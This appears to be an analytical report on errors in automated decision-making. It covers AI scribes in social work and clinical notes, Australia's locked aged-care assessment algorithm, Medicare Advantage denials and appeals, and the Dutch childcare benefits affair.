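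The check also matters to the public. Jed Meers of the Administrative Fairness Lab told the CELCIS webinar about an experiment in which English carers read descriptions of a care assessment. They rated the process much lower when the description did not mention that a social worker had checked the AI summary. When it did, some ratings were higher than for handwritten notes. The carers were reassured by the mention of a check, but a social worker who had only skimmed the summary for two minutes could also be described as having checked it.

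Most interviewees were enthusiastic all the same. Some had halved the time they spent on documents, while others saved two or three minutes here and there. People described working normal hours for the first time in years, clearing backlogs and paying more attention to families because they weren't taking notes. One said she couldn't imagine doing her job without the tool. Some thought it captured information they would otherwise have forgotten, a gain in accuracy that a count of false statements would not measure.

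These interviews cannot give an error rate because nobody compared a sample of filed notes with the recordings, and people who tried a tool and dropped it are probably under-represented. In Dumfries and Galloway, for example, the council trained 1,100 staff and has about 300 regular users. Bruff said it is hard to establish how often errors occur because councils evaluate the tools one by one and mostly measure efficiency. One social worker recalled that her team was asked how much time the tool had saved, "rather than a quality aspect".

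### Error counts in clinical notes

Medicine has better data. Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through the three products and obtained 565 notes. Some consultations were recordings of clinicians with actors playing patients, and the researchers wrote others. A language model proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each of these, with a third to break ties, and 618 remained. At least one of these appeared in 31.3% of the notes.

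Some of the 618 findings describe the same mistake. Depending on how duplicates are grouped, there were between 265 and 529 distinct errors, or about 0.5 to 0.9 per note. The errors were concentrated in allergies and medication, the patient's identity and the invented examinations, so many were in parts of the note that a later clinician would rely on.

The paper sets its count beside earlier work, including studies by Asgari, Taylor, Palm and Bergman and their colleagues.

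| Study | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues (2025) | 12,999 note sentences, checked by 50 doctors | 1.47% of note sentences false; 3.45% of transcript sentences omitted |
| Taylor and colleagues (2026) | 356 AI-drafted notes from real visits, checked by the physicians concerned | Accidental omissions in 18% of notes |
| Palm and colleagues (2025) | AI and physician-written notes for the same visits | False content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes |
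| Bergman and colleagues (2026) | 385 consultations in five countries | Errors in 24.4% of AI notes by automated review, 6.2% by clinicians' review |
| Fox and colleagues | 565 notes from three products | Verified failure in 31.3% of notes |

The 1.47% rate is a share of sentences, not notes, so it is not directly comparable with 31.3%. If errors occurred independently, the chance of at least one false sentence in a 20-sentence note would be 1 − 0.9853²⁰, or about 26%. Real errors probably cluster, which would make the share of affected notes smaller. Companies that sell scribes wrote or took part in the Asgari, Palm and Bergman studies. Fox and colleagues say none of the products they tested is their own.

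A measured error rate depends at least as much on the reviewer's strictness as on the product. When Fox and colleagues gave the same model the same evidence with a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of proposed errors that it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Under the most lenient standard, 97% of the sampled notes had a failure, compared with 28% under the strictest. The 31.3% figure is probably closer to a minimum than to a midpoint. A physician on the research team, who did not know which findings the models had confirmed, upheld 20 of the 21 confirmed findings, but also judged nine out of nine important rejected findings to be genuine. A council can learn very little from comparing two suppliers' published error rates unless the same reviewer applied the same instruction to both.

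Palm and colleagues' figure of 20% for physicians shows that people write false notes too. Parker suggests that notes from a responsibly used AI tool may be as good as those a stretched social worker writes, or better. In a clinical study, however, Reddy and colleagues (2026) asked 30 raters to compare notes from eleven AI products with notes from 18 people, without knowing which were which, and the AI notes scored lower on every aspect of quality. But the people in that study were writing up five standardised cases, not working at the end of a long day of home visits.

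All the figures from Fox and colleagues describe drafts before anyone edited them, so they measure the system's error rate, e, but not the catch rate. At the low estimate of 47 distinct errors in 100 notes, a practitioner who catches 90% of them leaves about 5, and one who catches 40% leaves about 28. Those catch rates are invented, but the interviewees' checking ranged from a quick skim to a line-by-line read, so their actual catch rates could easily differ by that much. An editor may also make a wrongful change by deleting a true sentence because she has forgotten the remark behind it.

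In Bergman and colleagues' study, unaided clinicians found errors in about a quarter as many notes as the automated reviewer did. If the reviewer was right each time, the clinicians missed the errors in most of the faulty notes. But the reviewer may have flagged harmless wording, and the two percentages alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

The amount of editing physicians do on an AI-written note does not show what share of its false statements they catch. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a research review, describes a study in which Morey and colleagues compared AI and human scribes in 710 emergency visits. Physicians typed more into the AI notes and spent longer on them. The AI notes scored about the same for quality as the human scribes' notes for adults, but lower for children. The extra typing could be corrections, additions or changes of style.

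### Time saved and time for checking

Randomised evidence mostly concerns clinicians' workload. Lukac and colleagues (2025) ran a three-arm trial of two products, DAX and Nabla, with 48,349 visits in the scribe arms. Both products improved physicians' scores on a well-being scale, and DAX also reduced their task load, according to *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*. But the researchers used a survey to learn about errors and did not audit the notes, so the trial can't show whether the records got better or worse.

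A smaller crossover trial by Webb and colleagues did score note quality. Eighteen emergency physicians used both DAX and a rival, Abridge, and the DAX notes scored higher, at 39 points to 36.5. The scale showed poor reliability in an older study of 220 emergency notes, where two ratings of the same note had a correlation of only 0.07.

Measured time savings are much smaller than the most favourable accounts from social work suggest. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports a study by Rotenstein and colleagues of 8,581 American clinicians, 1,809 of whom adopted a scribe. Adoption was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient time. Another group, described in *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*, cut its time on notes from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit, but colleagues without the tool went from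 5.0 to 4.7, so the group's time fell by only about 12 seconds more per visit than theirs. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a meta-analysis of 23 studies that found a moderate reduction in workload, but the results varied considerably and the research was generally of low quality.

Morgan's pilot team reported savings of up to nine hours a week on average. A survey of 350 social workers, cited in Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025), found that they spent 29 hours of a 45-hour week at a computer or on paperwork, so there is room for a saving of that size. But Morgan mentioned no comparison group, and the pilot relied partly on what staff said.

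These savings also limit how much more checking a service can add before the tool no longer saves time. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, a study without random assignment, physicians who used a scribe spent 72.6 seconds less on documentation per patient during their shift. Another minute and a quarter of checking per patient would cancel that saving. Social workers who save more time can do more checking, provided that their managers don't give them more work instead. One manager in the Ada Lovelace Institute's study wanted to test whether the tools would let staff make two home visits a day instead of one.

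### A false sentence in three documents

In an invented example, a social worker visits an 82-year-old widow, who says that since her husband died there seems little point in cooking for one. The AI-written draft of the case note contains the sentence "Client sees little point in going on since her husband's death." Two days later, the social worker reads the draft and corrects the daughter's name, but misses the false statement because it fits their memory of a sad conversation, and signs the note.

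The next week, a colleague who has never met the woman fills in a risk assessment. One question is whether the client has expressed suicidal thoughts. He finds the sentence, ticks "yes" and gives the date of the visit as evidence. The tick raises her overall rating to high, so he refers her to the mental health team with the words "suicidal ideation disclosed to social worker".

The colleague acted sensibly on the information he had. But the claim became firmer each time someone copied it, and a nurse who opens the file will find three documents that seem to confirm each other, although all of them depend on one sentence. If she asks the woman, a denial may not settle the matter, because people who have such thoughts sometimes hide them. The recording would settle it, if the council has kept the file. Later decisions can still rely on the entry, and a court may eventually read it. Bruff asked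 how much weight a court should give to AI-written records compared with manual ones.

An omission would cause the opposite error. If the woman had talked about taking an overdose and the summary had left it out, the colleague would have ticked "no", and the file would contain no sentence about the overdose for anyone to question.

### Ways to catch more of the errors

Some errors occur because the tool lacks information about the patient. Fox and colleagues gave the products no patient record, and many of the failures were invented identities and dates. Excluding those two types of failure reduces the share of notes with a failure from 31.3% to 24.8%. Connecting the tool to the case system might therefore remove about a fifth of the faulty notes, although this estimate comes from subtraction, not from a test of connected products.

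Software can also check the draft. Chung and colleagues (2026) gave an AI checker the patient's record and a generated summary of a hospital stay, and the best version of the checker agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in the summary. The outlook is worse for information the summary leaves out, and a companion paper by Fox and colleagues has "omission blindness" in its title.

A link from each sentence to the matching moment in the recording would let a social worker check a doubtful claim in seconds. It would have exposed the false sentence in the widow's notes immediately, but only if the worker had doubted the sentence enough to click. Links help less with omissions, because there is no sentence to attach them to. Researchers could measure the benefit by planting errors in drafts and comparing how many of those errors practitioners remove with and without the links.

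Some councils avoid the problem by banning the tools in statutory work, and some police forces have banned them from joint meetings with social workers and children because they doubt the tools' accuracy. Dumfries and Galloway relies on first-line managers to check that records are personal to the child and don't look as though AI wrote them. A manager who wasn't at the visit can do that well, but can't tell from the note whether the child said what was written down.

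## Home-care assessments that assessors may not change

Since 1 November 2025, two algorithms have decided how much the Australian government will pay for an older person's care at home and where that person stands in the queue for it. Unlike a social worker, who can delete a false sentence from an AI-written note, an aged-care assessor who thinks the software has given someone too little help has no legal authority to replace either result.

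The software is called the Integrated Assessment Tool. The money comes from Support at Home, a national programme that pays for services such as nursing, physiotherapy and cleaning. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that the health department insists the tool is not AI, because it uses rules-based classification rather than machine learning.

### From interview to budget

An assessor interviews the older person, usually at home, and enters the answers into the tool. The tool includes 11 clinically validated instruments, such as a depression scale and tests of memory, and the assessor uses those that fit the person's situation. One algorithm then turns the answers into a classification, which sets the person's budget. A second algorithm assigns a priority category, which affects how soon the person gets that budget.

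The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) described the first algorithm in documents released under freedom-of-information law. The calculation has three layers. The first covers what the person can do for herself, and the second takes account of the help she already has, for instance from a husband who cooks. The third adjusts for "compounding factors" that make her situation more complicated than that of other people with the same abilities and support. The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers, but not the regression equations (formulas with weights estimated from data) that make up the third.

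The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2026) lists eight classifications for ongoing services and three for short-term help. The annual budgets below applied from 1 November 2025. They come from *Support at Home classifications 1–8*, a guide by the care provider Trilogy Care, and from the comparison site Best Aged Care Australia (2026). The government adjusts the amounts every July.

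| Level | Annual budget (A$) | Difference from the level below (A$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,731 | – |
| 2 | 16,034 | 5,303 |
| 3 | 21,966 | 5,932 |
| 4 | 29,696 | 7,730 |
| 5 | 39,697 | 10,001 |
| 6 | 48,114 | 8,417 |
| 7 | 58,148 | 10,034 |
| 8 | 78,106 | 19,958 |

Someone who needs level 5 but gets level 4 loses about a quarter of her budget. A wrong priority category can cost her nearly as much as a year at level 4, because if she waits an extra three months without any support, she misses about A$9,924 of level 5 funding. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* reports a complaint from a family who learned that their mother, who has a progressive neurological disease and substantial needs, would have to wait ten to eleven months.

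Assessors still decide what goes into the calculation. They also prepare the support plan and approve some services, within the software's limits. They can set the tool's result aside to recommend residential care or a short-term option, such as the End-of-Life Pathway for people with three months or less to live. If someone finds an error in the assessment, the assessment delegate, who formally issues the decision, has 42 days to request a correction. But if every answer is accurate, an assessor who thinks level 3 is too little for a client can't move the client to level 4.

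### How assessors lost the override

Assessors had reason to expect to keep the final say. HelloCare (2025), an aged-care news site, reports that a workforce guide from May 2025 let them accept or adjust the tool's results, and the software had buttons for doing so. But according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, officials told a Senate hearing that the decision to remove the override was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. That budget came out in May 2024, so the government had decided to remove the power a year before the guide described it.

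The change took effect with a new Aged Care Act on 1 November 2025. In messages prepared for the day before, the department told assessors not to use the override "to alter an individual's ongoing home support classification", for example from level 3 to level 4. The department's reason was that it interpreted section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules, which sets criteria for each level, as allowing no ongoing classification other than the tool's.

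The override button stayed in the software for the short-term and residential options. Anyone who uses it has to give a reason, and the department said it would monitor overrides and raise any outside the guidance with the assessors' employers. These employers are contractors, and the department awarded them five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion in December 2024, according to ANAO.

The department also prepared answers to likely questions. It said assessors could not override the result for First Nations clients but should consider using culturally appropriate instruments within the tool. It also said that if the assessor, the delegate or the client disagreed with the result, the client or a registered supporter could ask for a reconsideration within 28 days. It gave assessors and delegates no equivalent route.

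HelloCare (2026) reports that Lynda Henderson, a consultant who was on the working group that designed the tool, considers the system a fundamental betrayal of what the group intended.

### The trial of 22,002 assessments

The department's main evidence for the algorithm comes from a trial that began in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments in three months. The trial was meant to gather data for a classification system, and the department hired Taylor Fry, a consultancy, to judge whether the data were fit for that purpose.

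Taylor Fry's reviewers mainly considered whether the data would support a classification that at first ran alongside funding decisions without determining them. They called this arrangement a prudent way to begin. They did not examine the model the department was building from the data, and they stated that it was "out of scope" to examine whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. They understood that the department would test the model substantially before using it, and that the results would help settle how much responsibility a person kept.

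This helps to explain why the department can cite 22,000 trial assessments while Aged Care Guide reports an admission at a Senate hearing that the algorithm was never trialled before launch. The trial supplied data for building a formula but did not test the finished formula as the only means of deciding what a person should get.

The data also had gaps. Assessors used each of two incontinence scales and the Geriatric Depression Scale in under 3% of assessments, or for fewer than about 660 people. The reviewers reasonably thought this was probably because few participants met the criteria for using them, but any weight the formula gives to those scales is based on few cases. Assessors also rarely used the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them how important the tests were. One of these tests was the Kimberley Indigenous Cognitive Assessment, the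 kind of culturally appropriate instrument that the department later offered First Nations clients in place of an override.

The Hindustan Times analysis *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening* describes a better way to validate such a tool. Researchers would assess many people, find out what care they need, and check whether those who receive that care do well. According to the article, there is no public evidence that anyone did this. Instead, experts looked at assessments and estimated how much support each person would need, and experts can disagree.

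The article also argues that combining the 11 instruments compounds their error rates. That isn't always true, because random errors can partly cancel out. The cut-offs between levels are a clearer problem, as they were in Arkansas. At the top of the scale, one wrong answer can cost a person nearly A$20,000 a year.

### Complaints, reviews and overrides

Reports on the tool often mix up complaints and requests for review. People can complain about anything, including delays or an assessor's manner, but they request a review when they want the department to reconsider a particular decision. The most commonly cited figure is for review requests. David Batt's *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, on the website of a Coalition politician, says officials told senators there were 989 in the five months after the tool's launch on 1 November 2025, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25.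 The analysis in Hindustan Times gives about 800, presumably from an earlier date. It also reports a 50% rise over three months in requests to the Older Persons Advocacy Network for information and advocacy, which aren't complaints either.

By Batt's figures, review requests rose from about 14 to 198 a month. The lock itself could have caused some of this rise, since an assessor who could adjust a result might have settled the matter before the client needed a review. The department says that assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. If they kept up that pace, the 989 requests would amount to about 1.2% of the assessments in those five months. We can infer little from this rate about how many results were wrong, because many clients don't know how the tool reached its result, and they have only 28 days to challenge it.

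Aged Care Guide gives the outcomes of 541 requests:

| Outcome | Requests | Share of the 541 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 24% |
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 17% |
| Withdrawn | 215 | 40% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 19% |

Reviewers therefore changed the result in 24% of these requests, or in 59% of the 224 in which they either affirmed or changed the decision. The second figure better shows what happens when a reviewer considers a case. Neither figure is the algorithm's error rate, because people who ask for a review, like those who appealed in Michigan, are not a random sample. Some successful reviews may also reflect assessors' mistakes rather than faults in the formula, because a reviewer who must apply the same Rules can change the level only by changing the answers.

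The documents that the department released do not include the most useful number, which is how often assessors overrode the tool before November 2025. Trained assessors could still adjust results when they completed the 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, so the records from that year may show where they disagreed with the software, in which direction and why.

When assessors cannot change the system's results, they can neither correct its errors nor wrongly change its correct results, so the error rate that remains is the system's own. Even an override rate would not settle whether the lock was a mistake, because it would show how many results assessors changed but not how many of those changes were improvements. The department could find that out by having independent clinicians, who are told neither the tool's result nor the assessor's, assess a sample of the people whose results were overridden.

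### The Ombudsman's report

In a report published on 26 October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often people received a wrong one. Orange City Life paraphrases Anderson as saying that many results were inappropriate, but without a count we cannot treat this as an error rate. His firmer findings concern how the department introduced, explained and supervised the system.

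Anderson found that the public had no adequate explanation of how assessment answers produce a result, and he called the tool a "technological black box". A year earlier, a departmental official had written in an internal email that the algorithm was not a black box and that independent experts could scrutinise it. Both descriptions are defensible. A fixed formula isn't opaque in the way that a large machine-learning model is, but outsiders can't check it if they haven't seen it. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, three weeks before the report. Anderson welcomed this but was not yet sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

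He also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. One called for plain-language explanations, a way to seek review, and public access to the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The other called for a body to monitor and audit such decisions. Several critics have compared the tool with Robodebt. Healthed thinks the comparison is not quite right, because Robodebt sent out debt notices without anyone looking at the individual case, while an assessor still meets each older person. But that meeting is of limited use if the assessor cannot act on what she learns.

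According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, government information gave the impression that earlier trials and consultations covered the current model. Anderson concluded that they concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, and that the department had not meaningfully consulted anyone about the current version. He also wrote that the department "may still not" understand key components of the legal framework it had created.

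The department had also not verified that all assessors held the clinical qualifications the system requires, or made sure that their employers met the quality-control terms of their contracts. This finding complicates the case for giving assessors more power, because an unqualified assessor might override a correct result. But she might also enter wrong answers, and under the lock nobody at the assessment has the authority to correct the result the algorithm produces from them.

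### Consistency and discretion

The department argues that aged-care funding is limited and that a standard calculation allocates it consistently and fairly. Two people with similar abilities and needs should get the same budget, whichever assessor visits them. The triage study showed that practitioners disagree when they judge the same case, and an assessor who has just spent an hour with a struggling client has more reason to raise the budget than to lower it.

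The average step between levels is about A$9,600 a year, so if assessors rounded 10,000 people up by one level, the extra cost would be about A$96 million a year, enough for roughly 3,200 budgets at level 4. On 30 June 2026, more than 390,000 people had ongoing packages and over 106,000 were waiting for their approved level of help, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. An assessor who raises a client's budget or priority never meets the people who wait longer as a result.

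It is less clear that a lack of money kept people waiting. Rebekha Sharkie, a member of parliament, said the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, attributed the underspending to providers' limited capacity. If he is right, a tighter classification would not by itself have got care to more people that year, although providers also have to divide their limited staff time among clients.

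The department has weakened its own argument about consistency. When newspapers reported on assessments that clients and providers considered cruel, it blamed what assessors had entered, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, replied that the department had missed the point. If the department is right that an assessor's answers can produce the wrong level, two people with the same needs can get different budgets because they had different assessors, which is the unfairness the lock was supposed to prevent.

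Barring assessors from changing results may also encourage them to use their discretion where it is harder to see. Where overrides are allowed, an assessor has to record a reason for each one, and the department can count them. If she instead learns which answers carry the most weight and adjusts them to reach the level she thinks is right, the file will look like an ordinary assessment. There is no published evidence of how often this happens, but it is a predictable response from people who feel responsible for a client and control only the form.

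A formula treats clients alike if they match on the facts it uses, and it may weigh some of their differences badly. Scarr, in *Senate Speech*, raised the case of a person with motor neurone disease, an illness that causes growing weakness, who had sought more support. On the day of the assessment, someone whose condition worsens every month may look much like someone with a stable disability. A more detailed formula could allow for this difference, but some clients would still have combinations of needs that its designers had not foreseen.

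Anderson recommended that delegates be able to replace the tool's result only when it is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department could then audit the reasons, compare assessors' override rates and use repeated disagreements to find faults in the formula. No evidence yet shows that such overrides would make decisions more accurate on balance, or that removing them did. Removing them also ended a useful source of information about where the algorithm fails.

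### Reviews and proposed changes to the law

Pressure to change the system grew during 2026. In April, the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called human oversight, transparency and review essential. Twenty-one federal politicians from different parties signed an open letter asking the government to restore human oversight.

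In mid-2026 the department introduced an escalation route for assessors to send it results they think are wrong. HelloCare dismissed this as a modest administrative fix, and Anderson doubted it was enough. Assessors can now object, but they have to persuade an official who has not met the client. When Anderson recommended changing the law, the department noted the recommendation and pointed to this narrower process for complex cases.

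On 16 October 2026 the government announced a strengthened review route for some decisions, and it expects a route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of the classification and priority mechanisms, due to report in the first half of 2027. That review could fill the largest gap in the evidence if it has clinicians reassess a random sample of clients and compares their judgements with the tool's results.

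The Parliament of Australia's *Support at Home Program* (2025) sets out the terms of reference for an inquiry by the Senate's Community Affairs References Committee, which covers assessment, co-payments, prices and access to services. HeadTopics reports that the committee's interim report, in November 2026, made 19 recommendations, including that the law be changed immediately so that clinicians could override the algorithms at the point of assessment. An override at that point could correct a result before the client received it, whereas a later review leaves an older person to recognise the error, ask for help in time and manage on the wrong budget until someone decides.

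Senators argued that the algorithms frequently underestimate people's needs, a claim the Ombudsman had not tested. They were also concerned about a priority mechanism for people with complex needs that the government had introduced only weeks before, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Recommends Review of Aged Care Co-Payments and Algorithm Oversight*. The department is reviewing whether the mechanism has adequate safeguards.

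Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on aged care, has introduced a bill to restore the override. The Change.org petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* says that the Senate has passed the bill and that the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives. A petition is weak evidence of what parliament has done, but assessors had evidently not regained the power by November, when the committee was still asking for a change in the law.

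### Computer-generated disability budgets

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disabilities, appears to be moving in the same direction. Healthed describes reforms in which tools score a person's disability and algorithms apply weightings that the public cannot see. If staff may amend the computer-generated budget, a planner who knows that a participant's main carer has just fallen ill can correct it. Otherwise, the participant has to seek a review, as Support at Home clients do now. The agency that runs the scheme could avoid one of the gaps in the aged-care evidence by publishing how often planners disagree with a generated budget and why, whether or not they can change it.

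## How one wrong decision leads to others and why it lasts

A wrong decision can recur for other clients when many cases share a faulty rule, and it can spread into later decisions about the same client when those decisions reuse a wrong entry. It can stand for years when an agency never learns what became of the people it refused, or when few of those people appeal. All four problems occurred in the Dutch childcare benefits affair, in which tax officials wrongly reclaimed money from tens of thousands of parents.

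### One faulty rule, many cases

Suppose 200 assessors each decide 100 cases a year and get 5% of them wrong, each for different reasons. Those 1,000 errors are spread across all kinds of clients, and a client who sees a different assessor next year will probably get the right result. If software instead decides the same 20,000 cases with a rule that is wrong for every client who has a certain feature, and 5% of clients have it, it also makes 1,000 errors. But those errors all affect the same kind of client, and next year's reassessment repeats them. Arkansas's software, which had miscoded cerebral palsy, would have misclassified the same people no matter how many assessors entered the clients' answers.

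A second opinion is much less useful when it comes from the same faulty rule as the first. If two assessors each err in 5% of cases, independently of each other, both are wrong about the same client in only 0.25% of cases. But a rule that errs in 5% of cases makes the same errors when it is run again, so the error rate stays at 5%.

Individual practitioners may also be unable to see the pattern. If one client in 200 has the feature, the rule produces 100 wrong results a year, but each of the 200 assessors meets such a client only once every two years on average and could easily take the wrong result for an oddity. An analyst with access to all the records is much more likely to find the fault. One correction then fixes every future case, which is an advantage over 200 assessors with separate bad habits, but past cases stay wrong until somebody reopens them.

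A contractor can spread a fault across organisations in the same way. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers cover more than half of the people on Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. One contractor, naviHealth, processed half of them. It denied 14%, while insurers that handled requests themselves denied 11%. Its patients may have differed, so the gap doesn't prove that naviHealth was wrong more often. But any flaw in its criteria or training would have affected half of the applicants at once.

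### Later decisions that reuse an error

One false sentence in the widow's case note ended in a mistaken referral. The chance of some such consequence rises quickly with the number of people who use the file. Suppose five later decisions draw on a record that contains a wrong entry, and each has a 20% chance of being affected. The chance that none is affected is 0.8 multiplied by itself five times, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one is affected is

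1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

This assumes that whether the entry affects one of the five decisions has no bearing on whether it affects the others. That is probably untrue of real files, because a fraud warning at the top of the screen will influence nearly everyone who opens the file, while a wrong date on page 40 may influence nobody. In the extreme case, where the entry affects either all five decisions or none, the chance that it affects at least one is only 20%. The average is still one affected decision per client, but the harm falls on fewer clients, who suffer five bad decisions each, instead of on many clients who suffer one each.

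Correcting the original entry does not change the copies in later documents, so the agency has to know who received the information and persuade each recipient to look again.

### What an agency doesn't learn about the people it refuses

If an agency approves a home-care package, carers visit and report how the client is doing. If it refuses, it usually records nothing more about her. Its database shows "refused" whether she manages well, falls in the bath or moves in with her daughter.

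The agency hears about some decisions that were too generous, because a carer may report that a client with 20 hours of help a week could manage with ten. It hears much less about decisions that were too strict, so if it adjusts its formula using the evidence it has, it will tend to make the formula stricter. The hospital algorithm that predicted costs had a related flaw, because care that a patient never received produced no bill for the model to learn from.

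A similar problem in fraud detection can reinforce itself. Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 claimants, and 10% of the claims in each group contain an error. Officials check 500 people in group A and find 50 errors, and check 100 in group B and find 10. A model that treats every unchecked claim as correct will learn that the error rate is 5% in group A and 1% in group B. Its results will direct more checks to group A, where officials will find more errors, and the next version of the model will learn from those. A model trained only on the checked claims would find a rate of 10% in both groups if officials had picked claims within each group at random, but in practice they pick suspicious ones.

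### Why appeals correct so few errors

Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 5,000 people and 10% of them appeal. If it reverses 60% of those 500 refusals, 300 people get the right decision and the other 4,700 refusals stand. The share of wrong refusals that appeals correct is the appeal rate multiplied by the reversal rate, here 6%. Better reviewers would make little difference, because even if every appeal succeeded, the 4,500 people who did not appeal would still have the wrong result.

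Medicare Advantage has unusually full data on this. Its insurers require prior authorisation for some care, meaning they must approve it before the patient receives it. KFF, an American health policy research organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%, in whole or in part. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those they reconsidered. Insurers therefore reversed about 380,000 denials, or 9% of the total, and about 3.6 million were not appealed.

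KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives less complete figures for 2025, covering only the largest insurers, which have 69% of Medicare Advantage members. These insurers denied 12% of non-urgent requests and reversed 67% of the non-urgent denials that people appealed. The 2024 figure of 80.7% also covers smaller insurers and urgent requests, so the difference doesn't show that appeals became harder to win. The 2025 disclosures omit the number of appeals, but if people still appealed 11.5% of denials, appeals corrected about 8% of denials that year.

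Nobody reconsidered the 88.5% of denials that went without an appeal, so the 80.7% is not the share of all denials that were wrong. If every decision on appeal was right, the appeal data alone are compatible with any share from 9%, if all the unappealed denials were correct, to 98%, if all of them were wrong.

Coding experts reviewed 250 randomly selected denials from one week in June 2019 for HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, and physicians examined the medical records for some of them. The inspector general estimated that 13% of denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. According to KFF, insurers reversed more than 80% of appealed denials in 2019.

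The two numbers can differ this much for several reasons. As in Michigan and in Australia's aged-care reviews, the people who appeal are not a random sample. A doctor may also add a missing document, so both the denial and the reversal could have been right on the evidence available at the time. Insurers also have a reason to reverse their own denials. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) points out that losing there hurts the plan's official quality rating.

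The Texas Medical Association's *Medicare Advantage Plans Wrongly Denied Prior Auth, Payment Requests, Fed Report Shows* puts the 13% error rate at an estimated 1,631 wrongly denied requests in one week, or nearly 85,000 a year if every week was the same. Patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019, and appeals reversed roughly 6 in every 100 denials. Even if all six were among the 13 wrong ones, seven wrong denials would have stood. The comparison is rough because the error rate comes from a sample of 15 large insurers, while KFF's appeal figures cover all insurers.

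Figures for care after a hospital stay show how little one can learn from a reversal rate alone. The first three columns come from the inspector general's 2026 reports, as KFF summarises them, and the last column is the second multiplied by the third.

| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed | All denials reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
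| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

The share of all denials that were reversed was similar for the three types of care, but among appealed denials, those for nursing facilities were reversed far more often than the others. The reversal rate also varied by insurer, ranging for rehabilitation from 14% at one to 86% at another, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. Even when an appeal succeeded, the initial denial had delayed this care by five to six days on average, often while the patient waited in a hospital bed.

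### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents who work or study can claim a benefit that covers part of the cost of registered childcare. The tax administration's benefits office pays it and reclaims any overpayment, for example when a family's income turns out higher than expected. Officials searching for fraud wrongly treated some parents as fraudsters and reclaimed large sums from them. The problems began in about 2004, according to *Jeugdbescherming en de toeslagenaffaire* (2022), a study by Statistics Netherlands (CBS).

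Parents came under suspicion in more than one way. Officials investigated whole groups, such as everyone who used a childcare agency they distrusted. They called this the 80/20 approach, after the assumption that 80% of people in such a group were cheating and 20% were innocent. From 2013 the office also scored the risk of new applications with a model that had learned from past applications officials had classed as correct or incorrect. Staff examined the new applications with the highest scores. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the office's use of applicants' nationality in the model had been unlawful and discriminatory.

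According to a 2021 investigation by Amnesty International, officials who received a high-scoring application saw no explanation of the score, so they could not tell whether it was high because of something suspicious or because of the applicant's nationality. They could only search the file for faults, and in a scheme with so much paperwork a careful search will often find one. A missing signature would then seem to confirm the score, although many files that nobody opened may have lacked one too.

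Under the recovery rule, if officials found a defect, such as a missing signature or a contribution that the parent had not fully paid, they reclaimed the benefit for the whole year. For example, a hypothetical mother who received €10,000 in benefit but paid only €1,800 of her required €2,000 contribution would have to repay the full €10,000. The rule applied to every parent with a similar defect, whichever official handled the file.

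Officials could also judge that a parent's form was wrong because of intent or gross negligence. Parents with that label did not get a repayment plan suited to their means, so they could be told to repay faster than they were able to. The tax administration also kept a register of fraud signals on about 270,000 people and passed some of this information to other public bodies. It is not known how many decisions elsewhere this affected. CBS describes the handling of such signals as careless and sometimes unlawful. People generally did not know they were in the register, so they could not dispute an entry.

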